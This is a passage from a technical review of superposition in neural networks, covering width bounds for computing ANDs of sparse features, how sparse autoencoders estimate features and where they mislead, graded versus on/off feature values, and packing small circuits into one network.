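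Each output unit adds the read-outs of its two features. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are active, so the natural cut-off for detecting that both are active is 1.5. A higher cut-off works better because there are far more chances to mistake one active feature for two than to mistake two for one. With 20 active features out of a million, about 20 million pairs have exactly one active feature, while only 190 have both active. Raising the cut-off leaves more room for interference in the 20 million pairs and less in the 190. At a width of 4,000, Li and colleagues' formula gives a cut-off of about 1.61.

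The required width also depends on what counts as success. One criterion is that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to 0 as the layer grows. Another is that the probability of having no wrong output at all goes to 1. For each criterion and cut-off, there is a critical width above which the layer succeeds and below which it fails:

| Criterion | Cut-off | Critical width when log k is much smaller than log m | Full formula for m = 10⁶, k = 20 |
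|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to 0 | 1.5 | 16 k log m | 5,400 |
| All outputs correct | 1.5 | 8 k log m | 4,700 |
| Expected number of errors goes to 0 | Optimised | 4 k log m | 3,400 |
| All outputs correct | Optimised | 2 k log m | 3,200 |

The eightfold range in the third column shrinks to less than a factor of two in the example. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0 and that of a million is 13.8, so log k isn't negligible. Even the full formulas are accurate only for large k. With the finite-size correction that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, the two widths for getting all outputs correct fall to about 3,300 and 1,900. These widths are in the middle of a gradual transition, where complete success is still less than 50% likely.

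The choice of cut-off can matter a great deal near the transition. In one simulation with 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², the raised cut-off gave entirely correct outputs on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while the cut-off of 1.5 did so on only 2 at the same width.

For m = k⁴, a network could use about a third of the width if it first rounded every feature to 0 or 1 and then computed the ANDs. Thresholding each feature separately needs 18 k log k dimensions, while computing the ANDs directly needs 50 k log k even with the best cut-off. However, rounding first takes an extra step and relies on every feature being either on or off.

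These widths all assume a random support. If an adversary can choose the support after seeing the directions, the critical width for a cut-off of 1.5 rises to order k² log m, because the adversary can activate k − 1 features that all push the same output in the same direction. The increase in width for worst-case inputs thus has the same form for computing ANDs as for reading single features.

### Many expected errors, almost no failures

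The two success criteria differ because errors come in clusters. Suppose one draw in a thousand contains a million errors and the others contain none. The expected number of errors per draw is then 1,000, although 99.9% of draws are error-free.

ANDs produce such clusters because they share read-outs. In the example with a million features and a width of 4,700, suppose that interference raises the read-out of one active feature from 1 to 1.3. This is very rare, but when it happens, the feature forms a false AND with every inactive feature whose read-out is above 0.2, causing about a thousand errors at once. Counting expected errors treats the 20 million pairs with one active feature as if each failed independently, when they all depend on the same million read-outs.

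Li and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme simulation in which 1,024 features are active out of 1,024⁶⁴, a number with 193 digits. The width is 1.5 times the critical width for getting every output correct with a cut-off of 1.5. All 4,096 draws were entirely correct, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Yet they calculated by numerical integration that the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Draws too rare to appear in the sample account for this entire average.

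No computer could store this many feature directions, so the simulation draws only the few largest and smallest read-outs, which are enough to determine whether any AND is wrong. The effect is much weaker with fewer features. With 1,024⁴ features (about 10¹²), the expected number of errors falls below one at 1.23 times the critical width, compared with 1.67 times for 1,024⁶⁴ features.

If a network's answer to each input is either right or wrong, a thousand errors on one input do less harm than one error on each of a thousand inputs. The probability that all outputs are correct would be the better criterion for such a network, but it is still strict, because a network can presumably tolerate a few wrong ANDs out of 500 billion.

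### Which guarantee fits a trained network?

To cause the largest error considered in these theorems, an input would have to activate the 20 features that overlap most with one read-out, and people writing ordinary text have no reason to choose that combination. Even an attacker who knows all the directions can choose only the input, and there may be no text that activates exactly those features. The worst-case width is therefore probably far larger than a network needs for everyday inputs, although it still matters for deliberate attacks and unusual combinations of features.

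Real inputs aren't uniformly random either, but Vompa's bound can still hold when features often occur together. It can also cover a corpus of ten trillion inputs at once with less than three times the width.

A more serious problem is that training fits the directions to the data, so they aren't independent of the support. Gradient descent can reduce the overlaps between features that are often active together, which would make interference on ordinary inputs smaller than it would be with random directions. It can also give related features similar directions, as with "Christmas" and "December", so that each raises the other's read-out. This helps when both are present but causes an error when only one is. The random formula could therefore overestimate interference on familiar inputs and underestimate it on unfamiliar ones.

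There is little direct evidence on how far learned directions depart from random ones in the way that matters here. Vompa cites studies that found language-model embeddings are spread unevenly overall but roughly uniformly within local regions. But each embedding is a sum of many features, so these studies don't establish that the individual feature directions are random. Vompa calls the connection between the theorem and language models speculative, and Li and colleagues leave correlated and learned directions as an open problem.

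For ordinary inputs, growth of order k log m is still the more plausible starting point, since it only requires most of the interference to cancel. Researchers can test this without assuming random directions by adding up the overlaps between each read-out and the features that are active together on real inputs, then checking whether the total grows more like √k or like k. The test requires reliable estimates of which features are active and what their directions are.

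## How features are measured in trained models, and what the measurement presupposes

No one has a list of a trained language model's features, so researchers estimate them from the model's activations. Most of these estimates come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained to reconstruct activations as sparse sums of learned directions. An SAE returns sparse, one-dimensional features whatever activations it receives, so finding such features is weak evidence that the network uses them.

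### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation vector h of one layer, usually at one token (a word or part of a word), and processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder computes one number for each learned unit, or latent. Each number is a linear function of h plus a bias, so it is a read-out.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to 0. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values on every input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a batch, so the number varies between inputs. A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each latent. Older designs apply a ReLU and penalise the sum of the latent values.
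3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction and adds the results, plus a bias, to get a reconstruction ĥ.

In symbols, with a for the latent values and σ for the sparsity rule:

a = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c) and ĥ = W_dec a + b.

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ over hundreds of millions of tokens. Some designs add the sparsity penalty to this loss, and many add a term that revives latents that have stopped firing. After training, researchers treat each column of W_dec as an estimated feature direction. They estimate the feature's firing rate from the share of tokens on which its latent is above 0, the feature's value from the size of the latent, and k from the average number of active latents per token, known as L0.

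An SAE's design can bias these estimates. For example, a penalty on latent values makes them too small. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured this effect on a tiny synthetic network. Refitting the values without changing which latents were active raised them by 22.5% in an SAE with the penalty, but changed them by 0.05% in a TopK SAE.

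### Which assumptions are built in

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the same weighted sum of directions that superposition theory assumes. A TopK SAE set to 64 returns at most 64 active latents on every token, even if the activations are random noise. So SAEs can't provide much independent evidence that the number of active features is capped or that each feature has one direction.

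SAEs are more informative about the other assumptions, that features are Boolean and independent. An SAE doesn't force its latents to be 0 or 1 or to fire independently of each other, so graded values and correlations in its output are at least some evidence about the network. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the activations and whether it still finds the same latents when the experimenter makes different choices.

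### A wrong sparsity setting mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. Their smallest experiment used five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, and an average of two were active at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions, the SAE moved away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were active, the component was negative. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

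This mixing lowers the loss. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and both have the value 1 when active. With the correct directions, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. Changing the first latent's direction to three parts feature 1 and two parts feature 2 reduces the average to about 0.15. An SAE with one latent for "feature 1 alone" and another for "both" would have no error, but it would have no latent for feature 2.

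The same thing happened with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore have given the wrong features. Setting L0 too high did less damage. Many latents were still correct at 18, while every latent was a mixture of features at 5.

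The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least. They used overlap because mixing one common feature into many latents makes those latents more alike. In two small language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also predicted labelled properties of text best when L0 was near that value. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

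They caution that the overlap can stay almost flat over a wide range of settings, so the method is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the right one. The method also assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. If training gives related features similar directions, the setting with the least overlap may not be the correct one. There may not be one correct setting for all latents, since at an L0 of 750 some seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

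### The part that SAEs don't explain

A good SAE still leaves some of the activations' variance unexplained, often 15% or more. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates whether this error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned yet. If each missing feature has its own direction, a linear function of h should be able to predict much of the error.

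They fitted such functions to 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on 97,000 others. The functions typically predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. They predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

Larger SAEs had less of the linearly predictable error. At a fixed L0, the remaining error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear, stayed at roughly the same share of total variance in the middle layers regardless of SAE size. A more powerful search for the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

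Some of the activations therefore don't look like a sparse sum of one-dimensional features, or at least not one that these SAEs can recover. Multidimensional features or ones that are active most of the time could produce this remainder. A wrong sparsity setting could also explain part of it. The comparison across sizes used SAEs with an L0 of about 60, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for a similar model, and the nonlinear error shrank when L0 was higher.

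One of their results favours the additive model. A linear function of h predicted the squared length of h almost perfectly. Perpendicular on/off features would produce this result, because each active feature would add a fixed amount to the squared length. Engels and colleagues consider the result reassuring, although it doesn't identify any particular feature.

### Near-random directions with good scores

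Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its latents can be described clearly in words and whether changing them changes the model's output as expected. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much these criteria prove in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but kept every decoder direction close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

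At an L0 of 160, these restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. Given a description of a latent, a language model identified the texts that activate it with 0.87 accuracy for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the country in which the model places Paris without changing the language spoken there, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

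A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows more learning than the term "near-random" implies, because the latent can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the restricted latents can be strongly aligned with real features. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to around 0.6, so learned directions matter. But the tests can't distinguish a latent that matches a feature from one that is only partly aligned with it, whose firing rates and values can be quite different from the feature's.

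Their synthetic experiment is more worrying for estimates of firing rates. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and L0. When some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. In that case, a survey of latents would miss most of the rare features.

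This test is unusually crowded. With random directions and features of equal size, the interference has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, so a threshold at 0.5 would produce many errors even with the true directions. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

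Even a latent with the right direction can have the wrong firing rate. In a well-trained SAE on a toy network, Bal found that 2 of the 22 features with a closely matching latent never activated that latent. Bal traces such cases to pairs of features with opposite directions. A comparison that ignores signs matches both features to the same latent, although the latent fires for only one of them.

### Does a network have one true set of features?

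SAEs that differ only in their random seed also learn different features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, acknowledge this as a reason to doubt that a network has one true set of features. They argue that the network may still have such a set, and that each SAE recovers only part of it.

Their first theorem assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k of m features, each with a non-negative value. Different sparse combinations must also produce clearly different activations. Finally, a richness condition requires that, for every set of k features, the combinations of values that occur do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For two features, this means that the pairs of values, plotted as points in a plane, must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

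Under these conditions, no alternative set of directions can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than k active features. An alternative set with the same m and k must be the same set in a different order. A set with fewer than m features must use at least 2k of them on some inputs, or 400 if k is 200. The proof links each true feature to the alternative directions that reconstruct it. If every input uses fewer than 2k alternative directions, each true feature can be paired with a different one, so the alternative set must have at least m directions. The theorem doesn't exclude larger sets that use k or more active features.

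On/off features fail the richness condition. If k features can each only be 0 or 1, they have at most 2ᵏ combinations, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. Features that never occur together also fail the condition. The theorem's uniqueness result therefore covers graded features that combine freely, rather than the Boolean features in many capacity proofs. On/off features might still be identifiable, but this proof doesn't show that they are.

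A second theorem covers SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features and are only approximately accurate. With the right sparsity setting, an SAE with n latents recovers every feature whose firing rate exceeds a constant times the combined firing rate of all features rarer than the n-th most common. Two such SAEs could agree on the common features and differ on the rest. If firing rates are inversely proportional to the square of a feature's frequency rank, the theorem guarantees that an SAE with 131,072 latents recovers only about the 360 most common features, ignoring the constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

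The test of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents, of which 32 to 128 were active at a time. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

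These matches are hard to explain if latents mostly stay near their random starting points. Suppose two latents each have a cosine of 0.8 with their own random starting direction, and the remaining component of each points towards the same feature. Their cosine with each other would be about 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7.

Stable latents could still reflect regularities in the texts or in the SAE's training objective, rather than the variables the network uses. Of the 131,072 latents for each of the two embedding models, Peng and colleagues found only about 11,000 with closely matching activity between the models. They haven't yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models, which the other checks used.

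### Realistic values of k and m

| Source | Model and layer width | Number of latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 | 73,728 | 80–320 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 4,096 | 131,072 | 80–320 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 | 32,768 | Best at about 200 |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models, 3,072 and 4,096 | 512–131,072 | 32–128 |

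For models of this size, reasonable working ranges are 50 to 300 for k and tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand for m. Larger models may have far more features. Peng and colleagues discuss an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The number of latents and the number active at once both partly reflect the experimenter's choices. The number of latents is fixed before training, and it can undercount features because the SAE misses rare ones, or overcount them because the SAE splits one feature into several. The experimenter sets the active count directly or controls it with a penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result gives some reason to prefer about 200 active latents to the lower counts of most public SAEs, but it comes from a few layers of two small models.

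The choice of k strongly affects the theory's predictions. Suppose the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B hold 32,768 features with random directions and equal values. With 60 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.16, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about 30 false alarms per token. With 200 active, the standard deviation is 0.29 and there are roughly 1,500 false alarms, more than seven times the number of active features. By Vompa's formula for typical inputs, 200 active features would need about 25,000 dimensions, eleven times as many as the layer has. If the true number is close to 200, the network can't have random directions, equal feature values and reliable linear read-outs of every feature together.

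## On/off values against graded values

A layer can store graded values in superposition. Vompa's formula for typical inputs covers any values between −1 and 1. It is harder to tell a weak feature from an absent one, or to keep graded values accurate over many layers of computation.

### The gap between off and on

When features are either on (1) or off (0), a threshold of 0.5 recovers the correct value as long as the error is below 0.5. Li and colleagues read out the AND of two features by adding them and applying a threshold of 1.5, which gives the same margin.

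If active features instead have values between 0.8 and 1, one of them gives a sum of at most 1 and two give at least 1.6. The best cut-off is 1.3, with a margin of 0.3. The required width grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the smaller margin alone multiplies the width by 2.8. If values can be as low as 0.5, the margin disappears, because two features at 0.5 give the same sum as one at 1.

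A network can avoid this problem by thresholding each feature separately before combining the results. This works even if features aren't exactly 0 or 1, as long as there is a gap between 0 and the smallest active value. The margin is half that gap.

Removing errors from graded values is harder. If a value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a layer can't correct every error of up to 0.1. When it receives 0.6, for example, the true value could be 0.5 or 0.7, and no single output is right for both. Rounding can remove these errors completely only if the allowed values are more than 0.2 apart, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Without such gaps, a network can still make the errors smaller by averaging several copies of the value.

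### Strong features hide weak ones

The standard deviation of the interference is the length of the vector of active values divided by √d. With 3,000 dimensions and 20 active features, each with a value of 1, it is √(20/3,000), or about 0.08. Raising one of those values to 10 increases the standard deviation to √(119/3,000), or about 0.20.

Under a normal approximation, the read-out of another feature with a value of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.15 would be on the wrong side of the threshold 3% of the time before the increase and 23% after it. Bringing the interference back to 0.08 would take about 18,000 dimensions. The strong feature is easy to read because its value is more than 100 times the interference it receives from the others.

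Many language models rescale their activations to a fixed length before each layer. Vompa points out that this scales the signal and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't make weak features easier to detect. After rescaling, the interference has roughly the same size on every input, but the strong feature reduces the signal from every other feature by a factor of 2.4.

Vompa also gives a condition for a threshold to separate active features from inactive ones. The smallest active value must exceed the largest error on an active feature plus the largest error on an inactive one. If neither error exceeds ε, a smallest value above 2ε is enough. His proof bounds the interference using the sum of the squared values, and replaces that sum with k only near the end. Keeping the sum and setting ε to half the smallest active value, x_min, gives

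d ≥ (8 Σxⱼ² / x_min²) ln(2m/δ).

For on/off features, the ratio of the sum to x_min² is k. With graded values, it can be much larger than the number of active features. The following widths are for a million features and a failure probability of 0.01:

| Values of the 20 active features | Σxⱼ² / x_min² | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 20 | 3,060 |
| 19 at 1 and one at 0.3 | 212 | 32,400 |
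| 18 at 1, one at 0.3 and one at 10 | 1,312 | 201,000 |

These figures assume the same threshold for every feature. If each feature had its own threshold, only the features that can be weak would need one this low.

The large widths also matter only if a later layer has to detect whether a weak feature is present. If it only needs each value to within 0.1, reading 0.05 as 0 is accurate enough. Graded values can even make this task easier, because smaller values cause less interference. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average square of 1/3, so they typically cause as much interference as features at 1 would in a layer three times as wide.

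### How unequal are the values in a language model?

Vompa trained SAEs with up to 32 active latents on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and one layer of the image model CLIP. In Qwen3-4B, a few latents had very large values, and the values of the rest fell off steeply. The values in CLIP were more even.

A steep decline in the active values makes it very hard to read all features at once. If each of 20 active values is 0.8 times the previous one, the smallest is only 0.014 when the largest is 1. The formula then gives a width of about 2 million for a million features, which is useless because a layer half that wide could give every feature its own dimension.

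But a decoder can use the decline by reading features in order of size. Matching pursuit finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution from the activations, and repeats on what remains. In the same example, the sum of the remaining squared values is never more than 2.8 times the square of the largest remaining value. By Vompa's formula, about 490 dimensions would keep the interference below half the largest remaining value at all 20 steps. This assumes the decoder subtracts each feature exactly and in order of size, which a real decoder would only approximate.

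Vompa compared SAEs by replacing the language model's activations with their reconstructions and measuring the increase in next-token loss. The loss increased by 0.100 for an ordinary TopK SAE and by 0.041 for one that uses matching pursuit. For an SAE that repeatedly adjusted all its estimates together, it increased by 0.098 to 0.132, depending on the number of adjustments. In CLIP, both iterative methods were clearly better than TopK and differed much less from each other. Vompa attributes this pattern to the steeper decline in the language model.

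That explanation is plausible, but SAEs measured the values, and an SAE can produce large values that don't correspond to strong features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if all activations lie along one direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly. For instance, an SAE could use two latents with directions 80 degrees to either side of the true one. To reconstruct a value of 1, each latent would need a value of 2.9, and most of their contributions would cancel. Vompa's SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, which could happen if a few directions account for nearly all of it. The results also come from a single layer and a dataset of simple children's stories, so the usual spread of feature values in language models remains uncertain.

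### Which bounds already cover graded values?

The main storage bounds, Vompa's width for typical inputs and Garg and colleagues' width for all inputs, allow graded values between −1 and 1. Both concern the error in the estimated value, so they guarantee detection by a threshold only for features whose values are large enough.

The bounds for computing depend much more on values being either on or off. Adler and Shavit's lower bound still applies to graded values, but the known constructions that compute ANDs use the gap between 0 and 1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the nearly quadratic number of outputs in Adler and Shavit's construction to thresholding after every stage. Li and colleagues also derive their critical widths for 0/1 inputs. So a theorem that computing needs more width than storing doesn't show how to compute with graded features in that width.

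### Computing absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of graded features. Each feature was 0 with some probability and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature takes two neurons if features don't share neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The network had 40 neurons and 100 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network shared neurons between features and represented more features than it had neurons.

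Suppose two features, a and b, share a neuron that computes ReLU(a − b). This neuron handles positive values of a and negative values of b. If a is 1 and b is 0, it outputs 1, which is correct for a but also adds 1 to the output for b. Elhage and colleagues found that the network controls such errors in two steps:

1. It gives the features unequal weights. For example, the neuron could compute ReLU(2a − b/2), with the output for a using half of the result and the output for b using twice the result. Each output is still correct when only its own feature is active. A value of −1 for b now adds only 0.25 to the output for a, but a value of 1 for a adds 4 to the output for b.
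2. A second neuron detects positive values of a and subtracts a large amount from the output for b. This makes the output negative, and the final ReLU changes it to 0.

The second step works because the correct output for an inactive feature is exactly 0, even though active features take graded values. If b were also active, the subtraction could erase its correct output, so the method works only if the two features are rarely active together.

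The network had only one hidden layer, and its inputs weren't in superposition, so errors could not build up. Its solution also depends on the training loss. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports neuron sharing on a related task when training penalised the fourth power of the error, but not when it penalised the squared error.

### Many small circuits in one network

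*Circuits in Superposition*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extends the theory from Boolean gates to small neural networks, called circuits, which can have graded activations. It packs many circuits into one large network and concludes that how many fit depends on their total number of parameters rather than neurons. The first version estimated the noise correctly for one layer but underestimated how quickly it grows over several.

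A revised version fits T circuits, each c neurons wide, into a network with d neurons per layer. It makes four assumptions:

1. The number of circuits active on any input, k, is far smaller than d/c.
2. An inactive circuit ignores small errors in its input.
3. Every neuron in an inactive circuit has the value 0.
4. The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The large network copies each circuit neuron's value onto several of its own neurons and reads it back by averaging the copies. Any two circuits share at most one of these neurons, and the assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

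The error in an active circuit then grows as follows:

1. In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons. The average squared overlap between two circuits is about c/d, so the leak from k active circuits has a variance of about kc/d.
2. In the second layer, these errors leak back into the active circuits. There are about T inactive circuits, and the overlap again multiplies the variance by c/d. The total is T × (c/d) × (kc/d) = kTc²/d².
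3. Each later layer adds about the same amount. After l layers, the typical error is of order (c/d)√((l − 1)kT).

A million circuits of four neurons each would need 4 million neurons per layer without sharing. With 20 circuits active and a typical error of 0.1 after ten layers, this formula gives about 540,000 neurons per layer, ignoring constants. The stricter requirement that every circuit be accurate on every input limits T to about d²/(k²c²), ignoring logarithms. This limit grows only as the square of the width, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially.

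The calculation depends on keeping inactive circuits off. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives small errors, but its ReLU outputs 0 as long as its input stays negative. Errors can therefore pass only through neurons that an active circuit uses. Without this suppression, the typical error would grow by a factor of about √(Tc/d) per layer. If the circuits together had 100 times as many neurons as the large network, errors would grow about tenfold at every layer.

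### Rotating vectors behind an on/off signal

A follow-up experiment tested the construction with circuits that rotate two-dimensional vectors. A plain rotation violates the second assumption, because it turns a small error into another error of the same size. No linear function would work either, because a linear function that maps all small inputs to 0 maps every input to 0.

The experimenters solved this by giving each circuit an on/off signal, α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

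ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is at least −1. When α is 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 for any small r. The signal therefore lets a graded value through in an active circuit and blocks errors in an inactive one.

The signal also has to survive many layers. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would preserve 0 and 1 but double a small error in an active signal at every layer. The circuit therefore uses two neurons:

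α′ = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This gives exactly 0 when α is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when it is above 0.75, so errors in the signal smaller than 0.25 disappear. The circuit doesn't correct the rotated vector of an active circuit, so errors there accumulate.

The experimenters set the weights by hand to fit 557 four-neuron circuits, or 2,228 circuit neurons, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. On average, active circuits did better than always guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations, and for the first four if only one circuit was active. The worst circuits failed earlier. With one circuit active, all 557 beat the guess for two rotations. With two active, all of them beat it for only one rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

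The theory was fairly accurate while errors were small, but in deeper layers the errors grew faster than it predicted. This was probably because some inactive circuits' signals rose above 0.25 and switched on neurons that should have stayed off. Those neurons let through more errors, which switched on still more neurons.

The calculations worked well when T(c/d)² was below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, c is the number of neurons per circuit and d is the number of neurons in the network. With four-neuron circuits and 1,000 neurons, this allows at most 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. At 10,000 neurons, the same limit would allow 25,000 circuits, which together have ten times as many neurons as the network. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't demonstrate it at a useful scale. Its task was also easier than a language model's in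 one respect, because the input specified which circuits were active and the same ones stayed active in every layer.

### Forcing a sparse autoencoder to use 0 and 1

Removing graded values is one way to test how much they matter in trained models. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a step to TopK SAEs that sets every positive latent value to 1. They did the same with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Their experiments used SmolLM2, a family of small language models.

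Replacing the original layer with the binary versions raised next-token loss more than replacing it with the graded ones. Some of the information in the graded values therefore matters for the model's predictions, at least when the number of active latents is the same. But part of the extra loss may come from training difficulties. Under a standard training method, nearly all the latents of binary SAEs stopped being used, so Quirke and colleagues had to switch to another method.

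Quirke and colleagues found that binary latents were usually at least as easy to describe in words as graded ones when every latent counted equally, but graded latents were often easier to describe when latents were weighted by how often they fired. In one layer, some binary latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no graded latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved information from weak latent values into these frequent latents.

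The value of a latent can also indicate which of several meanings applies. One graded latent fired on Python function documentation at values in the top 70% of its range, but in many unrelated contexts at lower values. Such a latent might represent a degree of "Python documentation", but interference or a mixture of features would produce the same pattern. Graded latent values are therefore weaker evidence for graded features than they seem.

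Knowing whether a feature is present often seems to be enough to identify labelled concepts in text. After fine-tuning, classifiers that used a few latents scored 2.5 to 7.4 points higher with binary transcoders than with graded ones in three of the four layers tested, but 5.1 points lower in the first layer. These concepts are categories, so the test provides little evidence about features whose value matters, such as the strength of a sentiment.

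Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work that rounded trained SAE latents to 8 bits, or 256 levels, to compress the data. Comparing the loss of SAEs with 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels per latent would give a better idea of how precise the values need to be. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that binary codes also change how much information an SAE needs for a given reconstruction error, so the comparison should account for the amount of information as well as the number of active latents.

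### Is on/off gating enough?

One objection to the Boolean theory is that most computation in language models is probably closer to continuous. Even the theory's most natural examples, such as induction heads, may not be Boolean. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that came after it will come next again. This seems to need only a yes-or-no match, but induction heads in real models also take the meaning of the text into account and do several other things.

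The rotation circuits suggest that a network can compute with graded values if an on/off signal controls when each value counts, and that only the signal needs exact error correction. Language models may do something similar. They have features that indicate whether they recognise a person or place, and these features affect whether they try to recall facts about them.

Storing a feature's on/off signal separately from its graded value would take relatively little storage. Suppose each of a million features has one direction for its on/off signal and another for a value between −1 and 1. With 20 active features, the sum of the squared values is at most 40 instead of 20. Vompa's formula then gives about 6,100 dimensions for reading every signal correctly on a typical input, twice the width needed for on/off features alone. At that width, the interference in each value has a standard deviation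 of at most 0.08, even for values too weak to detect by themselves.

Errors in graded values still grow with depth, so a long calculation with precise values would need more width or some other way to reduce errors. On/off gating could be enough for a network that needs only a few accurate steps or can tolerate rough values in later layers.

Researchers could look for gating by plotting a feature's read-outs over many texts, taken before an SAE sets the small ones to 0. A feature with an on/off signal should have one cluster of read-outs near 0 and another well above it, although interference would blur the gap. A single spread of values starting at 0 would mean that the feature can't act as its own on/off signal, but the network might still store that signal in a different direction.

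## Unequal importance and very uneven frequencies

Most capacity proofs require the same accuracy for every feature. In the encoding that Adler and Shavit use, for example, a single threshold of 1/2 recovers every feature exactly, whether it is active on half of all inputs or on one in a million. In training, however, ignoring an on/off feature raises the squared error by the feature's importance times its firing rate, so a layer can misread many rare or unimportant features and still have a low loss.

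### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active. Depending on these settings, the network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The transitions between these outcomes were abrupt.

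For independent, equally important on/off features, sharing is best when the firing rate p is below 1/2, as in the earlier two-feature example. If the second feature has importance I, the loss is Ip from ignoring it, p from ignoring the first, and (1 + I)p² from sharing. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is best only when p is below 1/11. These limits double if active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they were in the experiment.

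Shi and colleagues mention another outcome that Tom McGrath found by calculating the exact loss for a version without a bias. When both features are important and often active, their directions can align, so the network confuses them even though they are independent.

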